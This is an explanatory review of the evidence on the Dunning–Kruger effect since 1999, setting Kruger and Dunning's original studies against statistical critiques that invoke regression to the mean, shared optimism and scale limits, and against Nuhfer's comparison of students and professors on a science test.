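# Self-assessment accuracy and competence: the evidence since Kruger and Dunning's 1999 study

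## The 1999 finding and the questions later studies asked

Self-assessment accuracy is how closely people's judgments of their performance match their actual performance. Psychologists usually measure it by giving people a test and asking them to guess their score, or their rank among everyone who took it. Studies repeatedly find that low scorers overestimate themselves most, while top scorers overestimate themselves little or not at all. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, reported this pattern among students at Cornell University in the United States, and it is now widely known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

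The popular name, the Dunning–Kruger effect, covers both a result and an explanation of it, and much of the argument since 1999 has been over the explanation. This report uses *Dunning–Kruger pattern* for the result, whatever causes it. Kruger and Dunning's explanation, the *dual-burden account*, is that people who lack a skill also lack the insight they would need to notice the lack. Some researchers who have since tested this account accept the pattern but reject the explanation.

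### Jokes, logic and grammar

In each study, undergraduates took a test for course credit and then estimated how they had done. The researchers sorted them into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average estimate with its average result. Most of the estimates were percentiles, meaning the share of the group that a person outperforms. The researchers told the students that 0 meant the very bottom, 50 exactly average and 99 the very top.

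In the humour test, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were on a scale from 1 to 11. Each student's score was the correlation between their ratings and those of seven professional comedians. (Eight comedians replied, but the researchers dropped one whose ratings did not agree with anyone else's.) Students then ranked their own "ability to recognize what's funny" against that of the average Cornell student, and on average placed themselves at the 66th percentile. The 16 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th, while those in the top quarter placed themselves too low.

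Humour is hard to grade reliably, since even the comedians agreed only moderately. Percentile estimates have a weakness too, because people who rank themselves too high may be wrong about how well others do. The logical reasoning test dealt with both problems. It had 20 questions from a preparation book for the American law school entrance test, each with a definite right answer. The 45 students who took it estimated the percentile of their general reasoning ability, the percentile of their test score, and the number of questions they had got right. Another 84 students did the same for 20 grammar questions, in which they decided whether part of a sentence was correct or needed one of four rewordings. Finally, 140 students solved ten card problems before a training experiment that used the same test.

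The table gives the group averages for the bottom and top quarters.

| Test | Quarter | True percentile | Percentile claimed for ability | Percentile claimed for test | Questions right | Questions guessed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (20 questions) | Bottom | 12 | 68 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top | 86 | 74 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (20 questions) | Bottom | 10 | 67 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
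| | Top | 89 | 72 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Cards (10 problems) | Bottom | 13 | 55 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top | 90 | 76 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

People usually retell the logic test result, often saying that students at the 12th percentile thought they were at the 68th. That is correct, but the 68th percentile was their estimate of their general reasoning ability. They estimated that their score on the test itself was at the 62nd percentile.

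The same students' errors look less severe when measured in questions right. The bottom quarter got about 10 of 20 and the top quarter about 17, and both guessed about 14. The bottom quarter's guess was 4.6 questions too high and the top quarter's 2.9 too low, whereas in test percentiles the errors were 50 points too high and 18 too low. On average, the class guessed 13.3 right answers, close to the actual 12.9, but put its percentile on the test at 61, when the true average has to be 50. General optimism about rank therefore widened the percentile gap at the bottom and narrowed it at the top. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn't What You Think It Is*, a Scientific American article by a mathematics professor, calls the two raw-score errors "not terrible self-assessment by either group".

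If students with 10 right answers and students with 17 make the same guess, the guess carries almost no information about the score. The correlations between estimates and scores on this test ranged from .05 to .19, and none was statistically significant. The raw scores undermine the idea that only the unskilled were unaware of how well they had done. The groups were also small, with 11 people in the bottom quarter and 13 in the top.

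On the grammar test, by contrast, the top quarter guessed its raw score about right, the bottom quarter guessed 3.7 points too high, and the correlation between guessed and true scores was .54. Students had a real but imperfect sense of how they had done, and the weakest were the least accurate. On the card problems, the bottom quarter got nearly everything wrong but thought they had got more than half right. But these students could hardly have guessed too low, and the top quarter, who all had perfect scores, could not have guessed too high.

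Kruger and Dunning also tested whether poor performers can judge other people's work. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, they invited the bottom and top quarters back, 36 students in all, and gave each student five classmates' tests to grade. The top students' grades correlated .66 with the true scores on average, and the bottom students' grades .37. Everyone then looked at their own test again and made new estimates. The top quarter raised its estimate of its percentile on the test from about 70 to 80. The bottom quarter did not lower its estimate, even after seeing better papers than its own. Kruger and Dunning concluded that the best students know how well they did but wrongly assume that everybody else did well too, while the weakest are wrong about their own performance.

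### The dual-burden account

Kruger and Dunning (1999) wrote that unskilled people "reach erroneous conclusions and make unfortunate choices", and that "their incompetence robs them of the ability to realize it". This ability is metacognition, which *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes as recognising when one's own thinking has succeeded. A student uses it when they leave an exam knowing that they got question 7 wrong.

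Grammar shows why the idea is plausible. Writing a correct sentence and checking one require knowing the same rules. Somebody who believes that "between you and I" is right will write it and approve it on rereading. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explains how this would inflate people's estimates of their scores on a whole test. On every question, people choose the answer that looks most sensible to them. Poor performers choose wrongly more often, but their wrong answers looked sensible to them too, so they conclude that they did fine.

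The card problems fit this description well. Each showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and students had to choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other." The answer is A and 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule. A student who looks for cards that fit the rule, and so picks A and 7, can make the same mistake on ten problems and find every answer reasonable.

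Dunning reports another experiment, in which players searched letter grids for hidden words and then estimated how many they had missed. They guessed 18 on average, but the true figure was 154. This supports the general point that people don't readily notice gaps in their knowledge. It is weaker evidence that unskilled people are especially bad at noticing them, because the players as a group greatly underestimated how many words they had missed.

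The account has two parts, which need separate evidence. The first is that unskilled people judge their own answers less well. Earlier research already supported this. Novices were worse than experts at judging which physics problems are hard, and at telling whether a tennis shot had worked. The second part, which was new in 1999, is that this poor judgement makes low scorers overestimate themselves. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, point out that this is true only if judging an answer draws on exactly the same information as producing it. If people also have a separate source of doubt about their answers, they could be bad at a task and still know it.

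Kruger and Dunning thought their account applied only where knowing about a skill and being good at it are the same, as in grammar or logic. In golf, a player may understand the swing perfectly and still hit the ball badly. People also need enough knowledge to come up with an answer in the first place, which is why hardly anybody overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. Students outside the bottom quarter overrated themselves too, by about 6 percentile points on average, and Kruger and Dunning said their analysis could not explain this. They also recognized that regression to the mean (the tendency of a person who is extreme on one imperfect measure to be less extreme on another) would produce some of the pattern by itself, but argued that it could not produce all of it.

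### What a self-estimate can measure

A *global self-estimate* is a person's single judgement of their performance on a whole test, such as "I got 14 out of 20" or "I beat 62% of the class". Every figure in the table above is an average of these estimates or of the corresponding scores. The *signed error* is the estimate minus the true score. A student who guesses 14 and scores 10 has a signed error of +4, and one who guesses 14 and scores 17 has a signed error of −3.

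The *spread of error* is how widely signed errors vary within a group, usually given as a standard deviation. It matters because two groups with the same average error can differ greatly in how accurately their members judge themselves. For example, four students with errors of −1, 0, 0 and +1 have an average error of zero, as do four others with errors of −6, −2, +2 and +6, but the standard deviation is about 0.7 in the first group and 4.5 in the second.

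*Overplacement* means rating oneself too high relative to other people. *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, gives the example of a student who guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Overestimating one's own score is a different error. Moore and Healy found that on hard tests, people tend to overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tests, people tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. A study that records only percentiles therefore cannot show whether people misjudge their own performance or other people's.

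*Item-level confidence* is a person's rating of how sure they are of each answer. In a typical test, people choose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then rate how likely their answer is to be right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. With many such ratings, a researcher can check *calibration*, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who is 75% sure on average and right 75% of the time is well calibrated overall.

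A person can be well calibrated overall without knowing which of their answers are right. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, give the example of someone who correctly believes that 75% of their answers were right but is wrong about which ones. This person's global self-estimate would have a signed error of zero, but they lack *metacognitive sensitivity*, the extent to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Detecting this requires item-level ratings. McIntosh and colleagues note that someone who makes a single accurate global estimate may have good insight or may have made a lucky guess.

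### Three questions that often run together

Writers on the Dunning–Kruger effect often slide between three questions:

- Is the average signed error the same at every skill level?
- Is the spread of error smaller among skilled people?
- Do unskilled people process the evidence about their own answers less well?

The table above covers only the average signed error. The bottom quarters' self-estimates were far too high, and the top quarters' were not. This apparent difference depends on the units, as the logic test shows, and on sorting people into quarters by the same test scores used to calculate their errors.

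The 1999 figures show little about the spread of errors within each group. Kruger and Dunning did calculate absolute errors, which ignore whether a guess was too high or too low. By this measure, the top quarter was 16% more accurate than the quarter just below it on raw scores, but 23% less accurate on test percentiles. However, an absolute error reflects both the average error and the spread. A group in which everyone guesses four questions too high gets the same figure as a group in which half guess four too high and half four too low, even though the second group has no shared bias and is only imprecise.

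The question closest to the dual-burden claim is how well people process the evidence about their own answers, and answering it requires a measure that does not simply reflect the test score. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of somebody who answers entirely by chance. That person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, however good their metacognition, because the right ones are flukes. Low scorers will therefore tend to show low metacognitive sensitivity even if nothing is wrong with their judgement. *Metacognitive efficiency* corrects for this by measuring sensitivity relative to how well the person does the task. When McIntosh and colleagues gave 151 people a long series of pattern puzzles, sensitivity rose with performance, but efficiency was unrelated to it.

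The three questions can have three different answers, as a simple example shows. Suppose a quiz has 20 questions with two options each. Ana knows 16 answers and guesses 4, while Ben knows 4 and guesses 16. Both know which answers were guesses and expect half of them to be right, so Ana estimates that she scored 18 and Ben that he scored 12. Over many such quizzes, both have an average signed error of zero. But Ben's score depends more on luck because he guesses more, so the standard deviation of his errors is 2 questions and hers is 1. The average error is therefore the same at both skill levels, the more skilled person's errors vary half as much, and both people judge the evidence equally well. If both also added one point to their estimates out of optimism, the average error would be +1 for each and nothing else would change.

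So experts could make smaller errors without having better insight, and average errors could be equal even if insight differs.

### Skilled at what?

All three questions compare people by skill at the tested task, which is different from general competence, meaning education or overall ability. By "incompetent", Kruger and Dunning meant less competent than one's peers in one specific domain, and they did not claim that the same people would be incompetent elsewhere. The students in their bottom quarters attended a selective university and were well educated and able by most standards, so they were a poor sample for testing whether low general competence makes people misjudge themselves.

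Educated people tend to do better on many tests, so they may judge their own performance on those tests more accurately simply because they have more of the relevant skill. To find out whether education has any further effect, a study has to measure both education and skill and compare people who are equally good at the task. Broad knowledge could also make self-assessment worse, because it gives people more material from which to build a confident wrong answer. Dunning describes a survey in which people claimed to know products that did not exist. They did so more readily for Yamijitsu stereos and Barjolet cheeses than for Thompson drill bits, presumably because they knew something about Japanese electronics and French cheese but nothing that helped with drill bits.

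## How the pattern can arise without any difference in insight

Several researchers have argued that the Dunning–Kruger pattern would appear even if low and high scorers judged themselves equally well. The easiest way to see why is to simulate people with a chosen level of insight and analyse them as Kruger and Dunning analysed their students.

### Invented people

The mathematics professor who wrote the Scientific American article describes a simulation of this in The Conversation, an online magazine where academics write for general readers. The professor and colleagues created 1,154 fictional people and gave each a random test score and a random self-rating from 1 to 100. The self-ratings were unrelated to the scores, so nobody had any insight. The team then split the people into quarters by score.

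The four quarters have average ranks of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, the midpoints of their percentile ranges. Self-ratings average about 50 in every quarter, so the bottom quarter overrates itself by about 37.5 points and the top quarter underrates itself by the same amount.

The simulation proves less than people sometimes claim. Its invented people are all equally, and very, bad at judging themselves, so it shows only that the bottom quarter can look worst when its members are no worse at self-assessment than anyone else. It also matches the 1999 results poorly. In those studies, the bottom quarters put their test performance at the 53rd to 62nd percentile, and the top quarters' errors were less than half as large as the bottom quarters'.

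Two changes bring it closer. Make everyone somewhat optimistic, so that the average self-rating is 60, and give everyone a little insight, so that self-ratings rise by 0.3 points for each point of true rank:

estimate = 60 + 0.3 × (rank − 50)

| Quarter | Average rank | Random self-rating | Error | Estimate from the formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 50 | +37.5 | 48.75 | +36.25 |
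| Second | 37.5 | 50 | +12.5 | 56.25 | +18.75 |
| Third | 62.5 | 50 | −12.5 | 63.75 | +1.25 |
| Top | 87.5 | 50 | −37.5 | 71.25 | −16.25 |

Everybody follows the same rule here, yet the errors are now lopsided like those in the published graph. The top quarter's error is close to the observed errors (−18 for logic, −19 for grammar and −11 for the cards). The bottom quarter's error is 4 to 15 points smaller than observed.

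The 60 and the 0.3 are round numbers, and other values fit better. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which Dunning and Kruger co-wrote, averaged percentile estimates over four studies. People in the bottom quarter were at the 14th percentile on average and placed themselves at the 62nd. Those in the middle half were at the 52nd and placed themselves at the 65th, and those in the top quarter were at the 89th and placed themselves at the 69th. A straight line, 65.2 + 0.09 × (rank − 50), comes within about a tenth of a point of all three estimates. If the weakest people had a special deficit, the line might bend at the bottom, and it doesn't. But some of the individual studies are less tidy than the average. In a test of gun knowledge, for example, people in the middle half rated themselves lower than those in the top or bottom quarter did.

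A slope of 0.09 also means that self-ratings barely rose with actual rank. On this reading, insight is equal across skill levels because almost everyone has little of it.

On the *noise-plus-bias account*, everyone's self-estimates are imprecise and somewhat optimistic, and that is enough to produce the pattern. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, gave an early version. (This is Joachim Krueger, not Justin Kruger of the 1999 study.) Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman proposed a "noise plus bias" model in 2006. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, found that two assumptions can typically reproduce the real patterns: people place themselves closer to the average than they are, and on the whole they think they are better than average.

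The pattern arises only if people's estimates rise more slowly than their scores. Random error alone would not cause this. If everyone's estimate were their true score plus a random error, the errors within each quarter would cancel out and each quarter's average estimate would be correct. The slope of estimates against scores equals the correlation between them, multiplied by the spread of the estimates and divided by the spread of the scores. On a percentile scale both run from 0 to 100, so the estimates are unlikely to be much more spread out than the ranks, and an imperfect correlation will normally make the slope less than 1. People who are unsure how they did also tend to guess something typical, which narrows the spread of the estimates further. This is reasonable, and a Bayesian model of self-assessment, tested on grammar and logic quizzes, starts from the same idea.

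### Luck in the test

Suppose a few hundred people take a quiz of 20 true-or-false questions in a language that none of them can read. Everyone guesses and rightly expects to get about 10. The unluckiest quarter will average about 7 and the luckiest about 13. The bottom quarter has therefore overestimated its score by about 3 and the top quarter has underestimated by about 3, though both groups understood their chances equally well.

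This is regression to the mean, and it arises because researchers use the same score to sort people into quarters and to check the accuracy of their estimates. A low score that is partly due to bad luck puts a person in the bottom quarter and makes their estimate look too high. McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double dipping" in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, published in The Psychologist.

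Researchers can correct for this with a second, independent test. If they sort people by the first quiz and compare their estimates with their scores on the second, both groups in this example average 10 and the errors disappear. Real test scores mix skill with luck, so only part of the error should disappear. How much depends on the test's reliability, which is roughly how closely its scores match those from a repeat of the test.

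Ehrlinger and colleagues tried to measure how much of the pattern comes from statistical noise. They asked 124 students on a psychology course to estimate their marks as they finished an exam worth 40 points. The class scored 28.5 on average and guessed 32.0. The bottom quarter scored 22.2 and guessed 30.4, while the top quarter scored 34.8 and guessed 32.9. Five weeks later the students took another exam, and their marks on the two correlated at .50. The researchers used this figure as the reliability and divided the slope of the estimates by it to get the slope expected if luck did not affect the marks. On the regression line, this correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate only from 8.4 points to 7.2, and it reduced the top quarter's underestimate from 1.7 to 0.2. In percentiles, the bottom quarter's error of 49 points shrank by about 5. Ehrlinger and colleagues concluded that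 statistical noise explains little of the pattern among poor performers.

The correction's arithmetic is sound, but it is a weak test of the noise-plus-bias account. The corrected line has to pass through the class averages, so it does not change the class's general optimism of 3.5 points, which that account includes. The 7.2 figure also applies to students whose lasting level is 22.2, which was not true of the bottom quarter. They had scored 6.3 points below average on one exam, and with a reliability of .50, their lasting level would be only about 3.2 points below average, or roughly 25.4. Their guess of 30.4 was then about 5 points too high, not 8.

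The same figures allow a rough division of the errors:

| Source of error (points out of 40) | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average optimism of the class | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Luck on this exam | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| Remaining pull towards the middle | +1.5 | −2.2 |
| Total | +8.2 | −1.9 |

If low-scoring students had unusually poor insight, the remainder should be larger at the bottom, but it is slightly larger at the top. The split between luck and remainder is uncertain, because students who have just taken an exam may know that it went badly for them, and some of the change over five weeks will be real improvement or decline. But a smaller figure for luck would enlarge the remainder equally at both ends.

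Ehrlinger and colleagues could still object that the first row treats the 3.5 points as optimism that everyone shares, whereas on the dual-burden account they come largely from low scorers' mistakes. Quarter averages can't settle this, because they form the same straight line whether everyone is equally optimistic and pulls their estimates towards the middle, or self-knowledge improves steadily with skill.

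*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning's 2022 reply to McIntosh and Della Sala, cites a study that avoids double dipping. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) asked economics students to estimate their performance on an exam but sorted them by their grades in earlier courses. The pattern weakened somewhat but survived, so luck on the exam can't be the whole cause. However, the invented people who follow the formula above would also still show the pattern under this test, because luck plays no part in their errors.

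### Optimism and difficulty

The *better-than-average effect* is the tendency of most people to place themselves above the middle of their group. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite a company where 42% of engineers thought their work was in the top 5%, and a survey in which 94% of college professors thought their work was above average. This optimism makes the pattern lopsided. Regression alone raises low scorers' self-estimates and lowers high scorers' by similar amounts. General optimism raises both, which increases the error at the bottom and cancels part of it at the top.

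Krueger and Mueller tested this in a replication. When they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, the errors were no longer lopsided. None of the metacognitive variables they tried accounted for the errors. Kruger and Dunning replied that the tests were unreliable and the measures of metacognitive skill unsuitable. Krajč and Ortmann (2007), in *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?*, also criticize the dual-burden account, but they object that Krueger and Mueller use the better-than-average effect as an explanation when it needs explaining itself. That objection is fair, although a bias common to everyone would still not be a deficit particular to the unskilled.

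Burson, Larrick and Klayman showed that the bias changes with the difficulty of the test. As Moore and Healy also found, people rank themselves high on easy tests and low on hard ones, apparently because they forget that others find the test about as easy or hard as they do. Burson and colleagues gave University of Chicago students either 20 easy or 20 hard questions about their university and asked them to estimate their scores and percentiles. The easy quiz reproduced the 1999 pattern. On the hard quiz everyone's estimates dropped, and, according to Krajč and Ortmann's summary, low scorers were as accurate as high scorers about their percentile and more accurate about their score. Further experiments gave similar results for percentiles, one using several topics and levels of difficulty and another asking students to make short words from the letters of a long one.

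If the 60 in the formula becomes 40, so that people are as pessimistic as they were optimistic, and the 0.3 stays the same, the four errors become +16.25, −1.25, −18.75 and −36.25. The top quarter is now the least accurate, by the same margin as the bottom quarter was before, though nobody's insight has changed. This reversal doesn't obviously follow from the dual-burden account. If the unskilled overestimate themselves because they can't see their mistakes, they should also overestimate themselves on hard tests, where they make more mistakes.

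Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that Burson's team had used unfamiliar tasks, chosen to seem especially easy or hard. They added that Kruger and Dunning's own tests were not easy, since students got between 49% and 66% right on average, and that the weakest still rated themselves far too high. But the prediction by Burson's team concerns how hard a test feels. Ehrlinger and colleagues call the psychology exam challenging, yet the students who took part placed themselves at the 68th percentile on average, so the exam did not make people rank themselves low.

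Their study of a debating tournament has a similar problem. Debaters from 54 two-person teams guessed after each of six rounds whether they had won, and got no results until the end. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%, an overestimate of 37 points. The top quarter thought they had won 95% but had won 77%, an overestimate of 18 points. But the debaters as a whole also shared a very large bias, thinking they had won 75% of their debates when they had won 47%. The judges' marks are better evidence for the dual-burden account. On a 30-point scale where nearly all marks fall between 22 and 27, the bottom quarter guessed 24.9 and got 23.8, while the top quarter guessed 26.5 and got 26.4. These marks were also fairly reliable, at .85, and correcting for luck changed the bottom group's error by only 0.1 point. However, only 58 of the 108 debaters rated enough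 rounds to be included, and the top quarter of them numbered about a dozen.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also tested whether poor performers were only flattering themselves. They promised gun owners $5, and students $100, for an estimate within 5% of their true score. They told another group of students that a professor would interview them about their answers. The bottom quarter still overestimated their scores in every case. Krajč and Ortmann doubt that the money was much of an incentive, since people may have thought they had little chance of winning it. The results suggest that people believe their estimates, but that belief can come from optimism shared by people of all skill levels as easily as from a lack of skill.

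In a last analysis, Ehrlinger and colleagues asked which mistaken belief led people to misjudge their percentile. They calculated what each person's estimate would have been if they had known their own score, and then if they had known the average score. For poor performers, it was correcting their own score that made the estimate more accurate. This counts against the idea that they merely underrate other people, but it doesn't explain why they misjudged their own score.

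### Floors and ceilings

On the 1999 card problems, the ends of the scale limited how far the lowest scorers could underestimate themselves and how far the highest scorers could overestimate themselves. With such limits, even random errors push average estimates towards the middle of the scale. Krajč and Ortmann base their explanation on this effect, supposing that everyone makes the same kind of errors but that the scale cuts some of them off.

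Krajč and Ortmann's simplest example has four levels of skill, with 8 people at the lowest level, then 4, 2 and 1. Each person has a 30% chance of judging their level correctly, a 22% chance of being one level too high and a 13% chance of being two too high, with the same chances of being too low. Nobody can go below level 1 or above level 4, so Krajč and Ortmann remove the impossible errors and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. People at level 1 are then right 46% of the time, one level too high 34% of the time and two levels too high 20% of the time. On average they overrate themselves by 0.74 of a level, and the one person at level 4 underrates themselves by the same amount. Since far more people are at the bottom, the group overrates itself on average.

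Krajč and Ortmann argue that students at a selective university come from the upper tail of the ability range, where many people are near the cut-off and few are far above it. These students also learn little from their grades about where they stand, because grade inflation has bunched the marks together. At Cornell, the share of A's rose from 17.5% in 1965 to 40% in 2000. On this account, weak students therefore face a harder inference problem than strong ones, without being any worse at solving it. A more detailed version of the model, with about a hundred skill levels, also produces the underestimation among strong students, which is smaller than the overestimation among weak ones.

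The weak point in Krajč and Ortmann's proposal is the assumed shape of the skill distribution, which they inferred from admissions and the general distribution of IQ, not from the tests that the students took. In the psychology exam that Ehrlinger and colleagues studied, the bottom quarter scored 6.3 points below the class average and the top quarter 6.3 points above it, so the marks had no long upper tail. Luck in the marks could still have hidden a tail in the underlying skill. Schlösser, Dunning and colleagues (2013), in *How unaware are the unskilled?*, later tested the proposal empirically as a rival to what they call the "double curse" of the unskilled.

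*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) makes the most ambitious claim for floor and ceiling effects as an explanation of the pattern. It uses data from 665 economics students in Moscow who took a two-part statistics exam between 2016 and 2019. After the first part, students could predict their mark out of 100 for the whole exam, and 97% did. A prediction within 3 points of the actual mark earned a bonus point. The average mark was 39.8 and the average prediction 38.6, so the students were not optimistic overall, but weak students predicted too high and strong students too low.

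In Magnus and Peresetsky's model, each prediction equals the student's actual mark plus random noise, which has the same spread for every student. If the sum falls below 0 or above 100, the student instead predicts a mark a random distance inside that limit. Only this adjustment pulls predictions towards the middle. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artefact that needs no psychological explanation.

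That fit depends on how much noise there is, which they estimated in two ways. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make all the individual predictions most probable, gave noise with a standard deviation of 12.7 points, close to the 13.0 for the actual gaps between predictions and marks. But that amount of noise does not produce the near-perfect curve. The model's formulas then imply that students who score 20 will predict 21.4 on average and those who score 70 will predict 69.7, so the pattern almost disappears. Most students were too far from the limits to be affected by them, since an average mark of 40 is more than three standard deviations of the noise above zero.

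Magnus and Peresetsky got the near-perfect curve by instead choosing the values that brought the model closest to the smoothed average of the predictions. This put the noise at 29.6. In the fitted model, students who score 20 predict about 24, and those who score 70 predict about 64. But that much noise would make an average student's predictions miss by about 26 points (again as a standard deviation), twice the real figure. The model matches the average curve only by getting individual students badly wrong, so limits on the scale can't be the main reason for the pattern in Moscow.

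Ordinary regression to the mean is a likelier explanation. The students made their predictions before seeing the second half of the exam, so anything that went unexpectedly well or badly in that half changed their mark but not their prediction. They also seem to have relied on a sense of what a typical mark was. Average marks varied by almost ten points over the four years, from 33.3 to 43.0, while average predictions stayed between 37.5 and 39.3. Magnus and Peresetsky adjusted for these yearly gaps before fitting their model, which was sensible for their purpose but removed some of the best evidence about how the students arrived at their predictions.

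### Is a statistical pattern still a real one?

Dunning's 2022 reply does not rely only on corrections for luck. Among other examples, he cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, of whom 36 failed. Only 3 of the 36 realised they had failed before watching a video of themselves, and only 17 afterwards. No one sorted these students into quarters, so regression in its usual form isn't the problem. But the 36 need to be compared with the 59 who passed. If nearly everyone in the class believed they had passed, the successful students would look accurate without having any more insight than the others.

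Dunning's example about compound interest is harder for the critics to explain. If £100 earns 5% interest, compounded every year, it grows to about £265 in 20 years. People who think that money grows in a straight line say £200 and are quite confident, while people without that theory are more aware that they don't know. He reports that the Dunning–Kruger pattern is strongest where people hold a systematic misconception of this kind. Luck and general optimism would not make two people who both get a question wrong differ in confidence according to why they got it wrong. This supports the dual-burden account's claim that bad knowledge can make bad answers feel right. It also suggests that the overconfidence comes from particular false beliefs, which an unskilled person may not have.

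Dunning also cites a model of the grammar and logic data in which poor performers judge their own answers less well. Chris Dawson and David de Meza, however, reanalysed large replication datasets in *Psychological Review* with a method that allows for randomness in both scores and estimates, and found that the most able people were the most overconfident. This requires estimates to rise faster than true skill, with a slope above 1. In the psychology exam, the slope was about 0.2 before correction for luck and about 0.4 after it. Correcting for an unreliable test would not by itself reverse the pattern in that exam, so the reversal must depend on Dawson and de Meza's data or on other features of their method.

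Dunning's final point is that the misjudgements exist whatever causes them. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology course, those who got a D+ or lower in the final exam had expected a B− on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman, though sympathetic to the statistical critics, also writes on his blog that even if the pattern is entirely regression to the mean, low scorers are still overestimating how well they will do.

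One of Gelman's readers objected that if the cause is error in the test, the low scorers have not overestimated their ability; the test has underestimated it. That is true of the quiz that nobody could read, where the bottom quarter were wrong about their score but right about their ability. But someone who is optimistic, or who guesses a typical mark because they have little idea how they did, is wrong about themselves. By the rough division above, about 3 of the bottom quarter's 8 points of overestimation on the psychology exam came from bad luck, and the other 5 came from a mistake about how much they knew.

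## Students and professors on the same science literacy test

Edward Nuhfer, a retired geology professor, and four colleagues gave 1,154 people a science test and asked them how well they could answer it. The simulation with 1,154 fictional people took its size from this study. The team grouped participants by academic rank, from first-year undergraduate to professor, instead of by score. Bad luck on a test can push someone into the bottom quarter of scores but doesn't change their academic rank, so this grouping avoids the main statistical objection to the 1999 method.

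The team published two analyses of the data in *Numeracy*. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) showed that several common ways of graphing self-assessments make random numbers look meaningful. In *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017) concluded that most people judge themselves reasonably well, and that only about 5% deserve the label "unskilled and unaware of it".

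### The test and the self-ratings

The test has 25 multiple-choice questions about how science works, such as what makes a hypothesis testable and how science differs from technology. Scientists from five disciplines drafted nearly 80 questions and tried to write them so that knowing a lot of scientific facts would be no advantage (Nuhfer, Cogan, Kloock and colleagues, 2016, *Using a Concept Inventory to Assess the Reasoning Component*). The finished test has a reliability of .84.

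In the 2017 study, participants read the same 25 questions and rated how well they could deal with each one before answering any, so their ratings were predictions. Such "knowledge surveys" use a three-point scale, which Nuhfer describes in *Guest Edited Series on Self-Assessment* as no, partial and high competence. The 25 ratings together give a percentage, with a reliability of .93. In a popular account on Social Science Space (2023), students instead rate each question after answering it, as "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea".

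The signed error is the survey percentage minus the test percentage. Overplacement can't affect it because people did not have to guess how well anybody else would do. Both percentages come from the same 25 questions, whereas many earlier studies compared a test score with the answer to a single broad question about ability. But the main analysis adds up each person's 25 ratings, so it shows whether people predicted their total score accurately, not whether they knew which questions they would get wrong.

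### Average errors by rank

The team classed 448 first- and second-year undergraduates as novices and 69 professors as experts. The middle group had 593 third- and fourth-year undergraduates and 44 graduate students. Its average error in the table was calculated from the overall average of +1.2.

| Group | People | Average error (points) | Share of the bottom quarter by score | Share of the top quarter by score |
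|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second years | 448 | +2.1 | 61.3% | 17.4% |
| Third and fourth years, graduate students | 637 | about +1 | 38.7% | 64.8% |
| Professors | 69 | −2.4 | 0% | 17.8% |

The average errors are small and do not differ significantly between academic ranks. When Nuhfer and colleagues sorted the same people into quarters by score, the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared, for the statistical reasons in the previous section. They argue that grouping people by academic rank gives a more accurate picture. In percentiles, the gaps between academic ranks were larger, and professors looked less accurate than novices, perhaps because people near the top of a ranking have little room to overestimate.

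Average errors near zero are weak evidence of insight, though, as the team's own check shows. For each rank, they generated one pair of random numbers per member, one for the score and one for the self-rating. The average error was near zero in every rank because the random scores and ratings had about the same average, even though the ratings carried no information about the scores.

The real averages carry more information than the random ones because the real ranks differed in skill. The published figures imply that undergraduates scored about 72% and rated themselves at 74%, while graduate students and professors together scored about 86% and rated themselves at about 83%. But the higher ranks may have rated themselves higher simply because of their rank, without judging their own answers.

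Ratings rose by about 9 points while scores rose by 14, or roughly 0.6 points for each point of score. Luck on the test can't explain this, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out in a group average. The comparison by rank shows a mild Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the lower ranks rated themselves slightly too high and the upper ranks slightly too low. The pattern looks negligible partly because the ranks don't differ very much in skill.

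A defender of the dual-burden account could also object that grouping by academic rank removes the effect of luck but mixes skilled and unskilled people together. "Novice" here refers to years of study, and many novices were good at the test. About 60% of the first and second years scored above the bottom quarter, and 11% reached the top quarter. If only the weakest people badly overrate themselves, an average over all 448 novices would hide most of their overrating.

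The difficulty of the test also affects how accurate self-assessments appear. Before seeing any questions, participants read a short description of the test and guessed their score. Undergraduates guessed 75% on average and scored 72%. Their average guess was close presumably because 75% is a typical mark and this test happened to produce typical marks. On a test with an average of 50%, the same guesses would have made them look overconfident by 25 points.

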